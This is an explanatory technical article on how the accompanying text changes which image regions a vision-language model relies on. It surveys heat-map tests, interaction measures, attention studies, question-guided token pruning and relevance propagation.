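# How text changes which image regions matter in vision-language models, and how to explain it

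## What it means for words to change which parts of an image matter

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and a text and returns either a score for how well they match or an answer in words. Suppose the image shows a café table with a red mug on the left and a bowl of lemons on the right. If the text is "What colour is the mug?", the answer should depend on the left side of the image, and if the text is "What fruit is in the bowl?", it should depend on the right side. The pixels are the same in both cases, so the text must be what changes which of them matter.

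Vision-language models are harder to explain than image classifiers because the explanation depends on the text as well as the image. The standard explanation of an image classifier is a copy of the image with the important parts coloured in, but for a vision-language model this can't be produced until the text is given. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that the importance of an image region might change with the accompanying text, and that existing methods do not model this systematically. Most of them produce one map for the image and a separate set of highlighted words. How much these separate explanations miss depends on what "importance" means and what counts as a change in it.

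### Two ways of joining an image to a text

A vision-language model first turns the image and the text into lists of vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes the usual method for images. The program cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, flattens each patch into a row of numbers, and multiplies that row by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch. At that patch size, a picture 224 pixels on a side yields 196 vectors. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then mixes information across these vectors, so that each also carries some information about the rest of the picture. A region of the image is one or more patches. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token also gets a vector.

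A dual encoder processes the image and the text separately until the last step. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns the whole image into a single vector u(I), another turns the whole text into a single vector v(T), and the score is their dot product, f(I,T) = u(I)·v(T). People use these models to find the caption that fits an image, or the image that fits a caption.

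A decoder model is a language model that reads image patches as tokens alongside the words and generates an answer. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) describes a shift in the field from dual encoders to this design, which typically connects an image encoder to a large language model through a small network called a projector. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written. The quantity to explain, f(I,T), might be the probability of the word "yes" or the log-probability of a whole sentence.

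Most explanation methods need the model's output probabilities or internal values. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, compared explanation methods on open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and left out proprietary frontier models, whose interfaces do not expose these values. Such findings describe small and mid-sized open models and may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

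### Importance by removal

The most direct way to find out what a region contributes is to take it away and run the model again. Write I∖r for the image without region r. The importance of r under the text T is then

importance(r | T) = f(I,T) − f(I∖r,T).

If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 on the full photograph and 0.3 with the mug covered, the mug's importance for that question is the difference, 0.6. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) identifies 26 existing explanation methods based on simulated removal, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. They differ in how they remove parts of the input, which model output they measure and how they summarise the results.

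Removing a region from an image means replacing it with something else. The replacement, called the baseline input, is meant to be neutral, such as grey or blurred pixels for a region or padding tokens for a word. The choice of baseline affects the result. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, noticed that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas can make a classifier label it a balloon because of the sharp outline. Blurring avoids the outline but leaves coarse colours behind, and a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained from its surroundings. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs image regions in the pixels and encodes the altered image again at every step, which matters because patch vectors carry information about their neighbours. Xiu and colleagues replace a whole input with random vectors that have the same mean and spread as the real ones. An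 importance value is always relative to the chosen baseline, so finding that a region is unnecessary means only that the model does as well with that particular replacement.

Assigning such a number to every region produces a heat map. The simplest way to make one is to remove one patch at a time, but neighbouring patches often show the same thing, so removing any one of them changes the score little. RISE addresses this with random masks. It generates many small, random black-and-white grids, enlarges them to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifts them slightly. It then multiplies the image by each mask and records the model's score. A pixel's value is the average score over the masks, weighted by how visible each mask leaves that pixel. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

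### Three tests for a heat map

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the two tests that the field still uses most. The deletion test removes regions in the order in which the heat map ranks them, most important first, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is right the score should collapse early. The insertion test starts from the baseline image and restores regions in the same order, and here the score should rise early. With I_k for the top fraction k of the regions and I0 for the baseline image, each test boils down to an area under a curve:

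deletion = ∫ f(I∖I_k, T) dk, where low is good

insertion = ∫ f(I0 ∪ I_k, T) dk, where high is good

with k running from 0 to 1. *DEX-AR* (2026) gives the division of labour: deletion checks whether the model needs the highlighted regions, insertion whether those regions suffice. Petsiuk and colleagues, having seen the problems with fillers, used plain grey for deletion and blur for insertion.

In both formulas, the text T stays complete throughout. This did not matter in 2018, when the models tested were image classifiers and had no text. *Tracing the Evidence* runs two versions on decoder models, one that perturbs only image tokens and one that perturbs image and question tokens together, in at most 20 steps.

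The pointing test comes from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), which calls it the Pointing Game. A person draws a box around the object, and the heat map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box. The final score is hits divided by hits plus misses. The test doesn't run the model on altered input, so it measures agreement with a person. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road underneath it. A heat map that correctly marks the road loses points. Ky and colleagues therefore classify the pointing test as a measure of plausibility, meaning how right an explanation looks, and use "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the output depends on.

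### A shift in importance is an interaction

Some models could never show the effect from the café table. Let the score be an image term plus a text term, f(I,T) = g(I) + h(T). Then

importance(r | T) = g(I) + h(T) − g(I∖r) − h(T) = g(I) − g(I∖r).

The mug's contribution to the score does not depend on the text. A different question may raise or lower every score, but the same heat map applies to every prompt.

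The converse also holds. Suppose that removing any set S of regions lowers the output by the same amount, c(S), whatever the text. Then f(I∖S,T) = f(I,T) − c(S), which is a text term minus an image term, so the model is additive on every masked version of that photograph. The prompt therefore changes how much removing regions lowers the output if and only if the model is not additive on these masked versions. *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines interaction as the failure of additivity: two inputs interact if and only if no functions g1 and g2 satisfy f(x1,x2) = g1(x1) + g2(x2).

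A dual encoder's score is not additive because it multiplies the image vector by the text vector. In a simplified example, each vector has two coordinates, one for lemons and one for mugs. (Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and CLIP scales them to length one.) The full photograph gives (3, 2), and the photograph without the mug gives (3, 0). The caption "a bowl of lemons" gives (1, 0), and "a red mug" gives (0, 1). Removing the mug lowers the score by 3 − 3 = 0 under the lemon caption and by 2 − 0 = 2 under the mug caption. The image network has no access to the caption and produced the same two vectors in both cases, so the dependence on text came entirely from the final product. A decoder model combines patches and words in many successive layers, and the interaction can arise in any of them.

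### Synergy and redundancy

To put a number on the interaction, take the importance of r under one text and subtract its importance under another. If the region is the whole image and the second text is a neutral baseline T0, this gives

f(I,T) − f(I0,T) − f(I,T0) + f(I0,T0).

Game theorists call this quantity a Harsanyi dividend, as do Ky and colleagues. It is the score with image and text together, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither, which is added back because the subtraction removes it twice. It is zero for an additive model. The table shows it for four invented sets of scores, where each score is the probability of a correct answer.

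| Case | Neither, f(I0,T0) | Image only, f(I,T0) | Text only, f(I0,T) | Both, f(I,T) | Four-term difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Additive | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Conflict | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) illustrates the main cases with one photograph of lor mee, a noodle dish. The photograph and the question "What is the name of this dish and is it commonly found in Singapore?" show synergy, because neither is enough alone. The picture does not contain the question, and the question does not identify the dish. The photograph and a caption that already names the dish show redundancy, because they carry the same information and either can replace the other. With a question such as "Does the image contain food?", all the evidence is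 in the picture, and rewording the question adds nothing.

Redundant text can reduce a picture's importance to zero. In the third row, the picture's importance is 0.8 when the text is empty and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when the text is present, even though the picture still shows the answer just as clearly. An importance of zero can mean that a region holds nothing useful or that the text already provides the same information, and a heat map looks the same in both situations.

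The last row shows that the difference can be negative when the two inputs conflict, as well as when they repeat each other. Here the picture alone gives a confident right answer and the text undermines it, for instance by asserting something false. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which computes values of this type for pairs of words and patches, treats negative values as suppression. One has to check the four scores to tell suppression from redundancy.

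The four-term difference can also be zero when an input has equal amounts of synergy and redundancy, because the two cancel out. Xiu and colleagues describe the same problem in information theory, where the standard three-way quantity, interaction information, equals redundancy minus synergy and can be positive or negative. They instead use partial information decomposition, which splits the information that image and text provide about the model's prediction into four non-negative parts: redundancy, synergy, what only the image provides and what only the text provides. These parts describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, whereas the four-term difference describes one image with one text. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) also scores synergy and redundancy separately, at the level of individual words and patches. In its example of a film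 poster with a plot summary, a model that identifies the genre by combining the piano in the picture with the word "concert" behaves very differently from one that relies mostly on the summary, even when both predict the same genre.

Changes can also cancel out across the image. If a prompt makes the mug matter more and the bowl matter less, the total for the whole image may hardly change, so it helps to compute the difference for each region separately. Each region's difference still depends on what else was visible when it was measured, and some methods average over many combinations of visible regions.

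### The scale of the score

The score f can be defined in more than one way. A model that chooses between yes and no usually computes an unbounded number, the logit, and converts it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^−logit). This curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a region's importance can shift when f is the probability, even if the region's effect on the logit stays the same.

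If a model's logit is strictly additive and the mug contributes 2, removing the mug always lowers the logit by 2, but the drop in probability depends on the text. With a text that contributes 0, the logit falls from 2 to 0 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, a drop of 0.38. With a text that contributes 4, the logit falls from 6 to 4 and the probability from 0.998 to 0.982, a drop of 0.016, which is about 25 times smaller. The four-term difference is therefore 0 in logits but about −0.365 in probability, and a reader of the table above would mistake the probability figure for redundancy.

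Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome, a problem statisticians have dealt with for decades. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, calls an interaction removable if some change of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives an example with 1,000 simulated data points in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two inputs and some noise. A regression on the logarithm finds no significant interaction (p = 0.57), but a regression on the raw outcome does. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that when a treatment changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount, its effect on absolute risk still varies from patient to patient. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls an interaction "conceptual" if the underlying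 score contains it and "mechanical" if it comes only from the curve that converts the score to the outcome.

Both scales are valid, but they measure different things. Probability is the right scale for judging whether covering the mug would overturn the answer, and on that scale the mug does matter less under the second text. The logit is the right scale for judging whether the model weighs regions differently. Log-probability, a common choice for decoder models, does not remove the need to choose between them. In the example, covering the mug lowers log-probability by 0.57 under the first text and 0.016 under the second.

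Some changes survive any choice of scale. The 2007 review notes that if a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no transformation of the outcome can make the interaction disappear, and the same goes for a region that raises the score under one prompt and lowers it under another. A change of rank is just as robust. Under a fixed text, the most important single region is the one whose removal leaves the lowest score, and any rescaling that keeps larger scores larger leaves that order intact. If the mug outranks the bowl under one prompt and the bowl outranks the mug under another, the curve cannot be responsible. (The guarantee covers removals one at a time. Averages over many masks, as in RISE, can change order when the scale does.)

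### The answer being explained

A further difficulty in comparing heat maps for two questions about the café table is that the questions have different answers. The heat map for "What colour is the mug?" explains the probability of "red", while the one for "What fruit is in the bowl?" explains the probability of "lemons". The two maps would probably differ even if the question had no effect on how the model uses the image.

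RISE shows this with classifiers that take no text. In one photograph of two birds, the network ResNet50 scores "bird" at 100% and "person" at 39%. The map for "person" highlights the bird on the left as most of the evidence for that mistake. The maps for "bird" and "person" differ, even though the image and network are the same, because each map explains a different output.

In decoder models the target can change unnoticed, because the method builds the score from the model's own answer. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 is asked who made a painting. The model names Leonardo da Vinci when given the painting, and Van Gogh when the picture is fully blurred. Most tokens of the original answer, such as "was" and "by", are about as probable with the blurred picture as with the real one.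 The method therefore compares each token's log-probability with and without the image, keeps the tokens where the gap exceeds a threshold (leaving out the first token of the answer), and sums their log-probabilities to get f. This is a sensible way to explain one answer, but a new question brings a new answer, and f is then built from different tokens. The difference between the maps for two questions therefore mixes the effect of the question with the effect of the target.

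Holding the answer fixed solves this problem. The photograph has a red mug and a red napkin, so the answer to both "What colour is the mug?" and "What colour is the napkin?" is "red". If the probability of "red" depends on the left of the picture under the first question and on the napkin under the second, then the words have changed which regions matter for the same output. A pair of questions that are both answered "yes" also works.

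This control isn't possible in a dual encoder such as CLIP. The caption is the only text and serves as the class label, so changing it from "a red mug" to "a bowl of lemons" is close to asking a classifier about a different class. The interaction is still real by the definition above, as the two-coordinate example showed, but a shift in CLIP is a weaker finding than the same shift in a decoder model with the answer held constant.

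### Four views on how to explain it

Researchers who agree that the prompt changes which image regions matter disagree about what an explanation should look like. Some think a heat map is enough if it is recomputed for each prompt, as Xing and colleagues do. Others think an explanation must assign numbers to pairs of words and regions, as *MultiSHAP* does and, for dual encoders, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025). A third group would first measure how much of the answer the text settles without the image, because a map of the image explains little if the model would have given the same answer from its language prior, the patterns it learned from text. A fourth group looks for the explanation inside the model, by following the question through the layers to the point where it acts on the image tokens.

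## Evidence that the prompt changes which regions a model uses

Researchers test whether the prompt changes which regions a model uses by keeping a photograph fixed and changing the text. Most map the regions that seem to matter for each text and check whether the map changes. Some also intervene by enlarging the regions a map highlights, amplifying them inside the model, or discarding the rest of the photograph, and then check the model's answer. Interventions are better evidence because a map can shift to a region that has no effect on the output.

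Most of these maps show attention. In a transformer, each token takes in a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, and the weights are called attention weights. An attention map colours each image patch by the weight it receives as the model begins its answer. Making the map takes little extra computation because the model already computes the weights, but removing a patch with a large weight can have little effect on the answer.

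### Where people look

People look at different parts of a picture for different questions. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) measured this by showing crowdworkers a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asking them to sharpen the parts someone would need to answer the question. A second group saw only the partly sharpened pictures and answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original photographs, so the sharpened parts held nearly all the evidence. In a photograph of a game, people sharpened the floor for "What type is the surface?" and the player and racket for "Which game is being played?" These two questions also have different answers, so the target changes with the prompt.

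Das and colleagues then compared the human maps with attention maps from the question-answering networks of the time. They reduced each map to a 14 by 14 grid, ranked the cells and correlated the rankings. Maps from different people for the same question correlated at 0.62, while the best network's maps correlated with the human maps at only 0.26. A saliency model, which predicts where people look when viewing a picture freely, reached 0.50 without receiving any question.

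The saliency model did well mainly because questions tend to be about things near the middle of the picture. A map that marks only the centre correlates at 0.46 with the human maps. When the researchers removed every human map that correlated positively with this centre map, the saliency model's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11. The network's maps therefore contained a little information specific to the question. A map needs a baseline that ignores the question, because otherwise it can seem to depend on the question when it only marks where objects usually are.

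### Attention in later models

A fair comparison also keeps the model fixed. Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2022), in *Understanding Cross-modal Interactions in V&L Models that Generate Scene Descriptions*, found that attention in a captioning model spread more evenly over the picture when the model described the scene ("the picture is taken in a house") than when it listed objects. But they had fine-tuned the model on scene descriptions between the two measurements, which changed its weights as well as its output, so the difference in attention can't be attributed to the prompt.

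Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, kept the model fixed and found a way to remove the attention that has nothing to do with the question. Some patches receive large weights whatever the text is. The researchers therefore ran each picture twice, once with the question and once with the instruction "Write a general description of the image.", and divided one map by the other:

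relative attention(r) = attention(r | question) / attention(r | generic instruction).

Suppose a patch on the red mug has a weight of 0.02 under the question and 0.01 under the instruction, while a patch on the bright window has 0.05 under both. The raw map would highlight the window, but in the relative map the mug scores 2 and the window scores 1.

They measured relative attention on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, using 4,370 image-question pairs in which they had marked a single box containing the answer. For each pair, they added up the relative attention inside the box and divided it by the average for all boxes of the same size. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models tested (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL), which shows that attention in later models moves towards the region the question is about. The ratio can't be compared with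 the 0.26 from 2016 because it is based on a box rather than a human attention map.

The ratio was about as high for questions the models got wrong as for questions they got right, so attention in the right place doesn't guarantee the right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models locate small details but fail to perceive them. The target changed with the prompt, from a word on a sign to a description.

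In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the answer fixed by putting each question in three formats: open, yes/no and multiple choice. For the café table, these might be "What colour is the mug?", "Is the mug red?" and the first question again with a list of colours. A language model rewrote about 10,000 questions from GQA, a general benchmark, and 300 from V*, which tests fine detail in large photographs. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and traced attention through successive layers to include indirect routes from patch to answer.

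On GQA, 19% of the attention fell inside the box around the relevant object when the question was open, compared with about 12% for yes/no questions and 13% for multiple choice. On V*, the share fell by roughly half. The questions concerned the same fact in every format, but the correct answer is "red" to the open question, "yes" to the yes/no question and perhaps "B" to the multiple-choice one. A yes/no question also supplies the word "red", which the model would otherwise have to get from the picture. Even so, the comparison is better controlled than one between a question and a generic instruction.

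In many decoder models the image comes before the question, so the patch vectors can't depend on the question. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) confirmed this by asking two questions about one picture and finding identical patch vectors in every layer. Any shift in which regions these models use must therefore come from how later tokens use the patch vectors. When the question came first, the patch vectors did change, but the changes caused by the two questions were 92–96% the same.

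### Rewording the question

Paraphrasing a question should not change the map, because the paraphrase asks for the same thing and has the same correct answer. If maps changed as much between paraphrases as between different questions, the changes would be weak evidence that meaning affects the maps. However, most work on paraphrases measures answers rather than maps.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) paired 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 paraphrases. A language model checked that each paraphrase would have the same yes/no answer as the original for any X-ray. Rewording flipped the answer in 3% to 37% of cases, depending on the vision-language model. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", caused flips in 6–8% of cases, while changing "Is there X?" to something like "Is there any sign of X?" caused flips in 25–35%.

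They also examined attention in 200 cases where radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. The box received 8.4% of the attention when the answer flipped and 14.2% when it stayed the same. This compares two sets of questions, not the attention map before and after rewording. Findings that are hard to see could easily produce both weak attention and unstable answers.

A flipped answer doesn't show that the model switched to another region either. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the answers, with no detectable effect on accuracy. One of the systems, SlideChat, changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied, yet removing the slide or substituting the wrong one had no detectable effect on its accuracy, so its instability probably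 has little to do with where in the slide the evidence is. Stable answers don't show that a model relies on the image, either. In the X-ray study, MedGemma-27B flipped less often than the smaller MedGemma-4B, but it gave the same answer to a blank grey image 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller model.

Simple questions about ordinary pictures are more stable. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked for an object's colour in eight ways. Across its three main models, the result matched the one for the standard wording 93.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 93% in Qwen2-VL-72B but 80% in InternVL-26B, so larger models aren't necessarily more stable. *PARC* (2025) also found that models tolerate simple rephrasing better than changes that alter the expected answer, although long-winded rewordings still caused a lot of problems.

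Two studies tested whether rewording a prompt changes a model's internal processing. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried four extra paraphrases per task and found that the main route by which image information reached the answer stayed the same. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared nine wordings of one object-naming task. Each attention head, one of several sets of attention weights that a layer computes in parallel, contributed about the same amount under each wording. Both results suggest that a model handles a task the same way regardless of wording. They don't show whether it uses the same image regions, because a head can give weight to different patches on different occasions.

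None of these studies measures the distance between the map for a question and the map for its paraphrase. A simple experiment would compute both maps for the probability of the same answer, such as "yes", and compare the distance between them with the distance between maps for two different questions that also have the answer "yes". Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the change in attention maps comes from a prompt's meaning and how much from its wording.

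### Enlarging or amplifying the region

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the region found by relative attention was useful. Their program slides windows of several sizes over the relative attention map, selects one that stands out from its surroundings, crops the image to that window and enlarges the crop. The model then receives the original image, the enlarged crop and the question. The question and correct answer are the same with and without the crop, so a change in either can't explain a gain in accuracy.

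On TextVQA, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.5% to 45.4% for InstructBLIP. On V*, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 47.6%, and it reached 62.3% when the program first divided these very large photographs into blocks and computed a map for each. Dividing the photographs also gives the model more detail during the search. On GQA, where most objects are large, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

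The position of an enlarged crop matters a great deal, though any crop might help a little. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to crop the part of the picture most similar to the question, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 48.6% on TextVQA, less than a point above its score with no crop. For tiny writing, where the answer covers less than 0.5% of the picture, a crop around the true answer box raised its score from 39.4% to 70.0%.

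These gains show that relative attention finds regions containing the answer, but not that the model's original answer depended on those regions. In the cases that improved, the original answer was wrong. Deleting the region and checking whether the answer changes would test this dependence more directly. Cropping helps less with counting and relations between objects, where the evidence is in several places and one crop can't cover it.

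For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, Fan and colleagues directly increased the attention weights inside the box around the relevant object while keeping the total attention on the image constant. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points on GQA for both formats, and on V* by 2.0 points for yes/no and 2.9 for multiple choice. Increasing attention to the image as a whole added 1.6 to 2.7 points on V* but only about 0.2 on GQA. The position of the attention therefore affected answers on both benchmarks, while the total amount mattered mostly for fine detail.

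The effect is small, though. With 300 questions, the gains on V* are five to nine answers per format. On GQA, Qwen2.5-VL gave wrong answers in another format to more than 15% of the questions it had answered correctly in open form, and steering recovered 1.3 points of accuracy. Fan and colleagues call the misplaced attention the main cause of the errors. That claim seems stronger than these numbers support, although multiplying weights is a crude intervention and may understate the effect. The boxes came from the dataset's annotations, so the experimenters gave the model the right location. They did this only for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and the same help might have improved answers to open questions too.

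### Keeping 64 of 576 image tokens

The largest body of evidence from interventions comes from research on making models faster. LLaVA-1.5-7B turns an image into 576 tokens, far more than a typical question contains, and processing them takes most of the computation. Pruning methods discard most of these tokens before the language model receives them. Some methods use the question to choose which tokens to keep, while others use only the image. If the question determines which regions matter, choosing tokens with the question should preserve more accuracy than choosing the same number without it. Both kinds of method are scored against the same correct answers.

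The need for text is clearest when the task is to outline an object. The text names the object, so the useful image tokens very likely change with the request. *CLIP Tricks You* (Lee and Choi, 2026) gives the example of a sports photograph in which one request is for the player and another for the ball. A method that ignores the text keeps the same tokens for both requests and can easily lose the ball. Lee and Choi report that their method, which uses the text, beats existing methods by over 5% and keeps about 90% of the full performance after discarding two thirds of the tokens.

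Oh and Kim (2026), in *AnchorPrune*, compared several pruning methods on question answering, a harder test, using LLaVA-1.5-7B under the same conditions. VisionZip keeps the most prominent image tokens, and DivPrune keeps tokens that differ from one another; neither uses the question. CDPruner also favours variety but weights each token by its relevance to the question. AnchorPrune, their own method, first uses the question to choose up to half of the tokens it keeps. It then fills the remaining places without the question, choosing prominent tokens that are unlike those already kept.

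The table's two middle columns show the average over nine benchmarks, as a percentage of the score with all 576 tokens. The last two show raw scores on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and on TextVQA.

| Selection | Uses the question? | Average, 64 kept | Average, 32 kept | POPE, 32 kept | TextVQA, 32 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 tokens | – | 100 | 100 | 85.8 | 58.3 |
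| VisionZip | No | 93.0 | 86.1 | 68.8 | 53.2 |
| DivPrune | No | 91.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 53.0 |
| CDPruner | Yes | 94.2 | 92.6 | 87.5 | 52.9 |
| AnchorPrune | Yes | 96.2 | 93.9 | 85.3 | 54.2 |

Both methods that use the question do better on average, and the gap widens as the number of tokens falls. The comparison between CDPruner and DivPrune is more informative, because both select for variety and differ mainly in that CDPruner also weights tokens by their relevance to the question. CDPruner leads by 2.3 points with 64 tokens and 3.9 with 32, but DivPrune is slightly ahead with 128, at 96.5 against 96.1. When there are enough tokens to sample the image broadly, the sample usually includes the regions needed to answer the question.

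AnchorPrune's lead over the text-blind methods is harder to interpret because its second stage also differs from theirs. In a separate test on five benchmarks, Oh and Kim kept the question-guided group and chose the remaining tokens for variety alone. With 32 tokens, the average fell from 85.1 to 79.4, so a good part of the method's advantage comes from a step that ignores the question.

The benefit also varies widely between tasks. It is large on POPE, where the question names an object that a text-blind method may have discarded. On TextVQA, all four methods score within 1.3 points of one another, perhaps because writing stands out enough for text-blind methods to keep it. On ScienceQA, DivPrune scores 68.6 with 32 tokens, against 69.6 for the full model. The choice of tokens barely affects the score there, so such a benchmark can't show whether the question changes which regions matter.

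### Where text-blind selection does as well

Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B limit the claim further. The model produces 1,296 image tokens in the same experiments, and text-blind DivPrune beats question-guided CDPruner at every size: 91.9 against 87.3 with 256 tokens kept, 86.6 against 82.3 with 128, and 80.0 against 76.0 with 64. AnchorPrune stays ahead of DivPrune, but by only 0.8 points with 64 tokens. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, by contrast, CDPruner scores 92.9 and AnchorPrune 97.6 with 160 of 2,880 tokens kept, while the two text-blind methods score 86.9 and 80.7.

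The difference may come from how well each method measures relevance. CDPruner's result on Qwen shows that adding the question to a selection method doesn't necessarily improve it. The result doesn't prove that the question is irrelevant for Qwen, because a method that measures relevance poorly can discard evidence needed to answer the question.

In CLIP, the similarity between a patch vector and the text vector is a poor measure of whether the patch is relevant to a request such as "a red mug". Lee and Choi tested this measure on photographs with outlined objects and found that patches on the named object tend to rank near the bottom of the 576. They attribute this to CLIP's training, which never matches individual patches to words. The text vector is also a poor summary of the request. In the last layer of the text encoder, 68% of its attention goes to a marker at the start of the text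 and only 14% to the words that describe the object.

Oh and Kim therefore reverse the ranking for CLIP-based models and keep the patches least similar to the text. With 32 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, switching from raw to negated similarity raised the POPE score from 74.2 to 85.3, but the TextVQA score only from 53.7 to 54.2. Raw similarity scored lower on POPE than DivPrune, which does not use the question.

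The relevance score works better when negated, which raises some doubt about what the negated score measures. It may partly separate foreground from background, whatever the question is. Lee and Choi found that patches on the named object also have low similarity to CLIP's vector for the whole picture, which involves no text. Oh and Kim themselves say that the score is not a calibrated measure of relevance. A simple control would be to select the tokens with a question about something else in the same photograph and then ask the original question. If the tokens chosen for "What fruit is in the bowl?" worked just as well for a question about the mug, the gain would not come from the question. *AnchorPrune* does not include this control, so its results on CLIP-based models don't show how much of the gain comes from the question and how much from better foreground detection.

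## The first view: a heat map computed for each prompt is enough

The simplest way to handle regions whose importance depends on the prompt is to keep the heat map and include the prompt when computing it. Measuring a region's importance by removing it already takes the text into account, so each new question gets a new map.

A heat map for each prompt suits the people who most need explanations. *AnswerMap* (2026) gives the examples of a radiologist reading a machine-written report and an auditor checking a claim, who each have one answer and want to know which part of the image it came from. A heat map of 196 patches has 196 numbers and fits on top of the image, whereas a full set of word-region pairs for a ten-word question would have 1,960. Heat maps are also quick to compute. On a model with 4 billion parameters, *AnswerMap* reports 0.07 seconds for an attention map, 0.18 for one that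 also uses gradients, and 1.8 for one made by covering 64 parts of the image in turn.

Heat maps computed for each prompt are enough only if two conditions hold, and neither is guaranteed. Each map must correctly show which image regions mattered for its prompt, and any difference between the maps for two prompts must come from the model rather than from the method used to compute the maps.

### Relevance propagation

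An attention map from a single layer misses indirect routes from the image to the answer. The position where the model produces its answer may take little directly from the patch showing the mug but a lot from the word "mug", which took in information from that patch in an earlier layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use relevance propagation, which adds up the contributions from all these routes. Later methods are often compared with it.

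It is easiest to follow in a model that keeps words and patches in one sequence, as decoder models do. The method starts from one output y, such as the model's score for "red". For every attention weight in every layer, it computes the gradient of y, which is how fast y would change if that weight changed slightly. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the attention heads in the layer:

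Ā = average over heads of max(0, gradient × attention).

A large attention weight therefore counts for little if changing it would not affect the output.

The method also keeps a table R with one row and one column per token, where the entry in row i and column j is the relevance of token j to token i. Before the first layer, no information has moved between tokens, so R has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method then goes through the layers from first to last and updates the table at each one:

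R ← R + Ā·R.

At the end, the row for the position that produces the answer holds one number per token, and the numbers for the image patches form the heat map.

Suppose a model has two layers. In layer 1, the word "mug" attends to the mug patch with a gradient-weighted attention of 0.5. In layer 2, the answer position attends to the word "mug" with 0.4 and directly to the mug patch with 0.1. The patch's relevance to the answer is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. Two thirds of this relevance comes through the word, but an attention map of layer 2 would show only the direct 0.1.

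Some models process words and image regions in separate streams and exchange information between them in special layers. For these models, Chefer and colleagues use four tables, one within each stream and one for each direction between the streams. The tables between streams start at zero. When the text stream receives information from the image stream, they add R̄_textᵀ·Ā·R̄_image to the table for the influence of regions on words, where R̄_text and R̄_image are rescaled copies of the tables within each stream. Multiplying by these copies accounts for the mixing that already happened inside each stream.

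The prompt affects both the attention weights and the gradients in this calculation. We can choose any output y, so we can compare the maps for two questions with the same answer, such as "red". But the maps have no negative values, so a region that lowers the score for "red" looks the same as one with no effect.

To test the method, Chefer and colleagues removed image tokens step by step for 10,000 questions and measured accuracy. LXMERT, a model with separate streams, kept most of its accuracy after losing over 80% of its image tokens, starting with the least relevant. When the most relevant tokens were removed first, its accuracy fell steeply. Accuracy stayed above zero even with the whole image removed, because the model could often answer from the question alone.

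### Deeper models and longer answers

The method works less well in large decoder models. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-32B and compared its maps with the human attention maps collected by Das and colleagues. Relevance propagated through all layers had a rank correlation of −0.153 with the human maps, compared with 0.015 for plain attention averaged over layers. When Shen used only the last 12 layers, the correlation rose to 0.171. He attributes this to noise from early layers, which builds up as the table passes through a deep network.

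GLIMPSE keeps all the layers but weights each one by the size of its gradients times a factor that grows exponentially with depth. It also gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. The rank correlation rises to 0.250. Without the depth factor it drops to −0.167, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that late layers matter more.

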